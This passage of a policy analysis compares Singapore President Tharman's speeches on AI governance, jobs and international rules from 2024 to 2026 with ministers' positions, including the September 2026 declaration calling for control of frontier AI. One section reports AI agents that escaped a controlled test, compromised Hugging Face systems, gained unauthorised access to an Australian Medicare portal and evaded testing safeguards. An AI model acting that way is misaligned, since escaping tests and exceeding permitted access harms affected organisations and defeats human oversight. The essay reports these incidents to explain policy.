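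Tharman discussed the United States and China again in a lecture at the Stockholm School of Economics on 20 October 2026. *Will the world ever get to a multipolar order?* (Tharman, 2026) argues that the American-led order has ended and that no balanced order has replaced it. He said countries lack the capacity to act together on climate change, pandemics, peace, or the "guard rails to allow AI to progress without disaster". He wanted "bridge powers", large or small, to build coalitions that prepare the way for a reformed multilateral system. But he said no world order would be possible without both the United States and China, which have "the overwhelming share of global AI compute", and he called for new rules of the game between them. Their share of compute limits what other countries can achieve on frontier models without them.

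Several of his examples of successful bridge-building came from trade. When the United States dropped out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, Australia and Japan helped to rescue it. Countries have a reason to join a trade agreement because only members get the lower tariffs. But a country outside an AI safety agreement still benefits if the members prevent a disaster, and it doesn't have to follow the rules. Tharman's coalition would therefore need some reward that only members get. The obvious candidate is access to a large market such as Europe's.

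Small states can help in a more modest way by getting the two sides to meet. Tharman told Bremmer that neither Beijing nor Washington objected when Singapore hosted scientists from both countries at the 2025 conference that produced the Singapore Consensus. Their attendance is encouraging, though the Consensus is not binding.

### Productivity and first jobs

Tharman's argument about jobs also depends on the difference between what benefits a company and what benefits a country. In May 2025, he asked his audience to imagine a firm that uses AI to halve its workforce while producing as much as before. He gave no other figures, but suppose the firm has 100 workers who make 100 units. With AI, 50 workers make the same 100 units, so the firm's output per worker doubles. But if the other 50 find no work, the original 100 people still make only 100 units between them, so output per person across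 the whole workforce hasn't changed.

| What the other 50 workers do | Total output | Output per person in the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| None finds work | 100 | 1.0 |
| 25 find jobs making one unit each | 125 | 1.25 |
| All 50 find jobs making one unit each | 150 | 1.5 |
| All 50 find jobs making two units each | 200 | 2.0 |

The country gets the full doubling only if the new jobs are as productive as those of the workers who stayed. This supports Tharman's insistence on moving people into good jobs rather than just any jobs. The example assumes that the firm sells no more than before. If AI made the product cheaper and customers bought twice as much, the firm could keep all 100 workers and make 200 units. That seems more plausible for software than for tax returns, since lower prices would lead few people to file more returns.

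A firm can also shrink from 100 workers to 50 without dismissing anyone, by hiring no graduates and waiting for older staff to leave. This was Tharman's main worry at the Bangkok panel on 12 October 2026. According to Tham, he said growth alone would no longer create enough good jobs, and pointed to weak job creation in China and India even though both economies were growing quite well. He was particularly concerned about "first-rung" jobs, where graduates get their first experience. AsiaOne's *Don't fixate on one model* (2026) quotes him as saying that the decline was clearest in technology companies but was "becoming clear across the board in the US and elsewhere". He added that American demand for graduates had fallen for the first time in a century and their pay advantage over other workers had shrunk significantly.

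Those national figures don't establish that AI is the cause, since employers also hire fewer beginners when business is slow. The sharper decline in the sectors most exposed to AI is better evidence, though technology companies can have other reasons to cut back.

Tharman wanted governments to adopt a lasting policy of giving companies incentives to hire fresh graduates, as some did temporarily during the pandemic and the global financial crisis. A graduate who waits a year for a job loses skills and "trust in the future", and then has to compete with the next year's graduates too. The drawback is that governments would sometimes pay for hires that companies would have made anyway. He also wanted more internships and longer periods of work within degree courses, though not the same model for every country or field.

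Some people may create their own jobs. AsiaOne reports that Tharman hopes for "one-person companies", which can use AI to reach customers and get expertise cheaply. According to Tham, he cited an alliance in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that gives such companies shared access to computing power, AI models and professional services. In the worked example, these companies would add to the output of the other 50 people, but nobody yet knows whether they would produce as much as the jobs they replace.

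The panel's official subject was "small AI", meaning affordable applications built for local languages, infrastructure and budgets. Tharman had used the term more loosely in 2025, for useful work in fields such as health and farming rather than the contest over the biggest models. In Bangkok, Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, made the detailed case for it. He described a platform in India that would let a farmer who can't read point a phone at a diseased plant and get the right insecticide. Google is helping to build the platform, so small AI may still depend on the companies competing over the biggest models.

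Tharman has also become more cautious about AI in schools. In 2024 he looked forward to interactive tools to help a child stuck on grade-three maths. A year later he warned that much about AI encourages students not to "think long and hard", though he considered such thinking the only way to improve their minds. On 28 May 2026 he told a primary school celebrating its centenary that schools must hold on to their mission of nurturing character, according to Telok Kurau Primary's *We Must Uphold the Mission of Nurturing People* (2026).

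### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Tharman's views on AI have changed most clearly on jobs. In May 2024, he said nobody could tell whether AI would displace more jobs than it augmented, and he spoke of shaping the labour market 10, 15 or 20 years ahead. By October 2026, he was describing a decline in hiring that had already begun, and he said in Bangkok that this was "not a one-off shock" but "a whole new era".

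He also came to expect less from global institutions. In 2024 he hoped for norms with broad international acceptance. In 2025 he still wanted governance that included all countries, but suggested building coalitions in the meantime. By January 2026, he thought any new multilateralism would probably consist of separate arrangements for different domains.

Over the same period, he described the danger more bluntly but asked less of the great powers. In his 2024 speech, he warned about dominant companies but did not describe a race to AGI or accuse developers of putting safety second, as he did in 2025. At Davos, he thought agreement was possible only if countries were "realistic in wanting to guard only against the worst". He may well be right about what Washington and Beijing would accept, but such a narrow agreement could keep AI away from nuclear weapons and still leave companies racing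 to AGI.

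## Where do his speeches match the Government's line, and where do they differ?

Tharman and the ministers agree on most questions about AI. In May 2025 he was much blunter than Teo about the companies that build frontier models. Since September 2026, though, the Government has gone further than he had on international rules.

The verdicts compare Tharman's position with those of Wong, Teo, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan, and Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry.

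| Issue | Tharman | Ministers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and innovation | They have to go together (May 2025) | Good governance encourages innovation (May 2025) | Same |
| Sector rules | Regulate AI where it can do the most good (May 2025) | Match rules to the risk (May 2025) | Same, but silent on a Singapore AI law |
| AI companies' motives | Safety comes second (May 2025) | Companies have "huge financial incentives" (September 2026) | Sharper |
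| Pace of frontier development | Slowing down is tempting but unrealistic (May 2025) | It is too late for a halt (September 2026) | Same conclusion, different reasons |
| Pace of adoption in Singapore | No timetable | About a decade (October 2026) | Silent |
| International rules | Coalitions now, global governance later (May 2025) | Explore a UN convention (September 2026) | Different: ministers go further |
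| Jobs | Give firms incentives to hire graduates (October 2026) | Ask firms to train junior staff (October 2026) | Same worry, sharper remedy |
| War | Humans should make the decisions (May 2025) | Humans should stay in charge (September 2026) | Same |
| Democratic debate | AI hardens social divisions (May 2025) | Fakes damage trust (September 2026) | Sharper |

### Governance and sector rules

In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, delivered the morning after Tharman's 2025 gala speech, Teo (2025) encouraged the audience to read his speech in full. She said the Government's position had "always been that good governance enables and encourages innovation", a point Tharman had made the night before. Their agreement is unsurprising, since he was still in the Cabinet when IMDA published its first framework in 2019.

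They also agree that rules should fit the use. Teo called Singapore's approach practical and risk-based, with legislation where there were clear gaps, such as fake videos of election candidates. Ministers also worry that some sector rules slow the use of AI, a concern Tharman did not raise. Wong has promised to review such rules, whereas Tharman spoke of rules in healthcare as a way to keep patients safe. Both can be right, since some rules, such as one that requires a paper signature, may delay a useful tool without making anyone safer.

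Tharman noted that the European Union had "gone further" than Singapore's healthcare guidelines by legislating, but he did not say whether Singapore should have an AI law. As president, he may not criticise domestic policy, so he could hardly have said much more.

### The companies' motives

Teo took up two of Tharman's phrases and softened both. He had described "inherent tensions" between the interests of the leading AI companies and those of society. She said his speech made people think about "the inherent tensions of AI's progress", which leaves out the companies. He had wanted "coalitions of the willing" to write rules and safety benchmarks. She said the people at the conference already understood the idea instinctively, as their attendance showed. She came closer to his argument near the end, when she spoke of a race against "powerful incentives to take excessive risks with AI", but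 she didn't say whose incentives.

Sixteen months later, ministers were franker. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that companies with frontier models had huge financial incentives to continue. The day before, at the Asia Society in New York, he had said that anyone who claimed absolute control of an AI's kill switch, "even the creator of the AI", was fooling people (*Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, IANS, 2026). Neither remark goes as far as Tharman's claim that safety is a secondary objective for these companies. Balakrishnan used the companies' incentives to explain why a halt was impossible, while Tharman used them to argue that the companies shouldn't set the rules.

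The difference also appears in their comparisons. Tharman likened the companies to fossil fuel producers, whose profits depend on the product that does the damage. Teo compared AI with aviation, and CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) reports her saying that Singapore was building safeguards alongside adoption. Her comparison is friendlier to the companies, because airlines have their own reason to care about safety: they lose passengers after a crash. But it also implies stricter regulation, since aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, which is far more than Singapore asks of AI developers.

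Ministers may be milder partly because they want these companies in Singapore. In October Wong described the country as an open system that AI firms from around the world could plug into. Ministers, unlike the President, have to deal with these firms, and accusing them of neglecting safety would make it harder to attract them.

### Two kinds of pace

Tharman and Balakrishnan both reject a slowdown in frontier development, but partly for different reasons. Tharman found a ten-year delay tempting but rejected it because countries wouldn't agree and some would free-ride. At the UN, Balakrishnan gave similarly practical reasons, including the rivalry between the superpowers. At the Asia Society he went further and said he did not believe in halting AI, or even in "just putting the brakes on". An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would largely remove Tharman's main objection,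 but it might not remove Balakrishnan's.

*S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reports a conversation on 12 October in which Wong and Tan Su Shan, chief executive of the bank DBS, discussed how fast Singapore's own firms should adopt AI. Tan asked whether Singapore was taking "the harder road" of adopting AI a bit more slowly so that nobody was left behind. Wong said Singapore had chosen the harder road, and sketched a scenario in which AI spreads over a decade or so, giving workers time to retrain and find new jobs. He expected a strong backlash against the technology if it caused mass unemployment instead.

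It isn't clear how the Government would hold adoption to that pace. At the 2026 National Day Rally, Wong said Singapore would not hold back on new technologies just because they were disruptive, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *NDR 2026 Focuses on Resilience and Technology* (2026). The measures he described in October were retraining, support programmes and advance notice of layoffs. These help people who lose their jobs but don't stop a firm from automating quickly, and the Government's grants encourage firms to start sooner. Foreign competition adds to the pressure, since a Singapore company would find it hard to take ten years to adopt AI if its rivals abroad took three.

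Tharman has not proposed a timetable. At Davos in January, he said that Singapore would face the challenge of AI sooner than many countries because it is small, open and reliant on technology to compete (The Straits Times' *Singapore to face AI challenge sooner than other nations* (2026)). If so, Singapore may not be able to choose its own pace.

Wong's decade refers to how quickly AI spreads through workplaces, whereas the ten extra years that Tharman considered in 2025 refer to when the world reaches superintelligence. If a Singapore bank is slow to automate its call centre, that does not delay the next frontier model.

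### The September 2026 declaration and the UN proposal

Until the autumn of 2026, Tharman and the ministers had similar expectations of international rules. In June Wong called an agreement on AI governance between the United States and China "a tall order" in the near term, though he was glad that their leaders had discussed AI safety (The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026)). Tharman had been about as cautious at Davos.

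In July, the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models had acted beyond the tasks they were given, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) describes two cases. One OpenAI agent broke out of a controlled test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour and released six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct by its models.

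Five days later, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a declaration that Finland and Norway had initiated. Wong signed it with leaders from 19 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, but not the United States or China. The signatories pointed to AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and they made three requests:

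- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

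A capability threshold might be the point at which a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If evaluators found that a model had reached it, states would meet. The signatories did not set any thresholds or say what such a meeting could decide. The declaration's wording is weaker than a call for binding government oversight, which is how Garekar describes it. Even the request for "mandatory" testing is ambiguous, because the leaders addressed it to companies and did not say who would enforce the testing.

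In a post on 22 September, Wong wrote that AI's risks cross borders and that countries had to find practical ways to build common ground. The same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At Davos, Tharman had said that vulnerable countries are sometimes the first to want guardrails, and that the major powers eventually follow. By late September, the vulnerable countries had made a start, but the United States showed no sign of following.

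Tan gave more detail at a forum on China on 24 September. He wanted countries to agree on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should apply, and how to report incidents, "so that competition does not become recklessness". Once a model crossed a threshold, developers might restrict access to its dangerous capabilities, limit the tools it can use, log what it does, and make sure operators can intervene. Countries would not all have to regulate AI in the same way.

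Balakrishnan raised the matter at the General Assembly two days later. He said the world had to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, such as the one on climate change, sets out principles and creates institutions, and countries negotiate the details later. He also called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do. He wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models.

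He suggested that AI might need an international institution to set technical standards, and cited the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which work very differently. The telecommunication union's standards help networks in different countries connect, so a country that ignores them mostly hurts itself. The atomic agency also sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and a state that is doing so has a strong reason to obstruct them. Verifying limits on frontier AI would be more like the inspectors' job, and probably harder still, given Tharman's point about counting algorithms.

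On paper, the Government has now gone further than Tharman did in 2025, when he recommended sector rules and coalitions. It has put forward the idea of a UN treaty and endorsed testing aimed directly at frontier developers, whom sector rules barely reach. The declaration is narrower than his proposal in one respect, because only political leaders signed it, whereas he also wanted scientists, companies and civil society in his coalitions.

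But a promise to explore an idea is only a weak commitment, and at the end of July Teo was still unwilling to make Singapore's own AI guidance mandatory. The Government can reasonably be open to compulsory tests of frontier models while keeping that guidance voluntary if it thinks frontier models are far more dangerous than ordinary business applications. Compulsory tests are also easier for Singapore to support because it has chosen not to compete in building the largest models, so foreign companies would bear most of the cost.

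The Government also remained keen on AI itself. At a conference on 8 October, Wong discussed how countries should deal with powerful AI systems going rogue and urged Singapore to seize the AI opportunity before the boom ended (CNA's *‘No boom is forever’* (2026)).

### Jobs and who shares the gains

Wong spoke with Tan Su Shan on the same day as Tharman's panel in Bangkok, and both men talked about graduates' first jobs. Wong explained that AI threatens these jobs because new hires often do routine work that it can take over. But new hires also learn from that work, so a firm that automates all of it saves money now but may have too few experienced people later.

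Their remedies differed. Tharman wanted lasting government incentives for firms that hire graduates. Wong wanted employers to train and mentor junior staff, and said the Government was working on this with employers and unions. Wong's approach costs the state less, but a firm can leave training to its competitors and then hire the people they trained. A subsidy deals with this better because it pays part of the cost of taking on a beginner. Tharman was addressing an international audience of finance ministers and central bankers, as AsiaOne reports, so his proposal was not a criticism of Singapore's policy.

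Tharman is also more certain than the Government that AI has begun to damage jobs. In June Wong said that disruption was coming but that "no one knows" what will happen to jobs. In September Balakrishnan said Singapore was concentrating on workers whose tasks would change, because it was less certain whether particular jobs would disappear. By October Tharman saw graduate hiring falling across the American economy.

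Tharman and Wong agree on who should benefit from AI. At Davos, Tharman wanted the gains "distributed up and down the workforce", and Wong wants them to be broad-based. *Singapore's PM promises AI will lift workers, not leave them behind* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Wong promised in his August National Day message to use AI to create better jobs and to invest in retraining. Their views on schools are also close. Wong doesn't want students to use AI as a shortcut and thinks they must still learn basics such as algebra, which fits Tharman's insistence on thinking long and hard.

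### War and democratic debate

Tharman and the ministers both want humans to keep control of weapons. Singapore told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it had national principles for military AI, covering responsibility, reliability, robustness and safety (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It also takes part in an international process on responsible military AI. A year later, Balakrishnan asked the General Assembly whether it wanted a human or an AI to hold the nuclear button. Tharman mainly fears that AI could escalate a conflict that neither side intended. National principles can make Singapore's own systems safer, but escalation depends on what both sides' systems do, so he wanted the United States and China involved.

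Tharman's concern about democratic debate is broader than the ministers'. Balakrishnan warned that convincing fake images and videos would leave people less sure of what they see and hear, and Parliament has banned realistic fakes of candidates during elections. Tharman worried that AI and social media were forcing people into bubbles and hardening divisions. A ban on fakes does little about that, because genuine clips can also turn people against one another.

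### Did he influence the Government?

Teo's speech in May 2025 is the clearest public sign that ministers took notice of Tharman. She quoted him and recommended his speech, but a minister would naturally be polite about a president who had spoken at her event the night before. She also changed the meaning of both phrases she borrowed.

Ministers had also made some of Tharman's points before he did. Balakrishnan (2023) delivered *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System* to the General Assembly in the month that Tharman became President, eight months before the first gala speech. Balakrishnan said that AI agents able to negotiate and make transactions would profoundly affect societies, politics and economies, according to CXOTV News' *Singapore Urges United Nations to Address AI Risks*. In September 2025, four months before Tharman spoke at Davos about guarding against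 the worst, Balakrishnan told the Assembly that AI could help with peacekeeping but "requires guardrails" (United Nations, 2025).

The incidents that the AI companies disclosed explain the Government's position of September 2026 much better than Tharman's speeches do. If he had led the Government to that position, it would probably have begun to shift soon after his speech in May 2025, but Balakrishnan's call for guardrails that September was still very general. The large change came about two months after the companies disclosed the incidents. Leaders who had no particular reason to listen to Singapore's President acted at the same time. Finland and Norway started the declaration, and President Erdoğan of Turkey separately called for an international legal framework.

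The incidents can't explain his warnings, because he described the race to AGI more than a year earlier. He was ahead of ministers' public statements on the companies' incentives, and the incidents probably made it easier for ministers to speak more openly. That doesn't mean he persuaded them, since Teo may already have believed what she said about excessive risks.

Much of the remaining agreement probably reflects views that Tharman and the ministers already shared. He worked alongside several of them for years, and they even use similar examples. At the UN, Balakrishnan said that when countries can't reach broad agreement, some can cooperate through flexible arrangements, such as the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and bring these into the global system later (AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026)). This is close to Tharman's argument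 for coalitions, and less than a month later, in Stockholm, Tharman praised the rescue of the same trade pact. Neither had to copy the other, since a small trading state has obvious reasons to favour such arrangements.

Press coverage can make the President's argument and the Government's policy look like one campaign. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *AI can't be left to competitive forces alone, Singapore president says*, reported Tharman's case for a coalition alongside Singapore's push for cooperation on safety research. The critics who said in 2023 that he was too close to the ruling party to be independent would expect that overlap. Their complaint was about the presidency in general rather than AI, and it fits better with Tharman and the Government sharing a view than with him leading the Government to it.

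Tharman may still have influenced ministers on AI in private, where Shanmugam thought a president should give his opinions. Tharman's public speeches would not show this.
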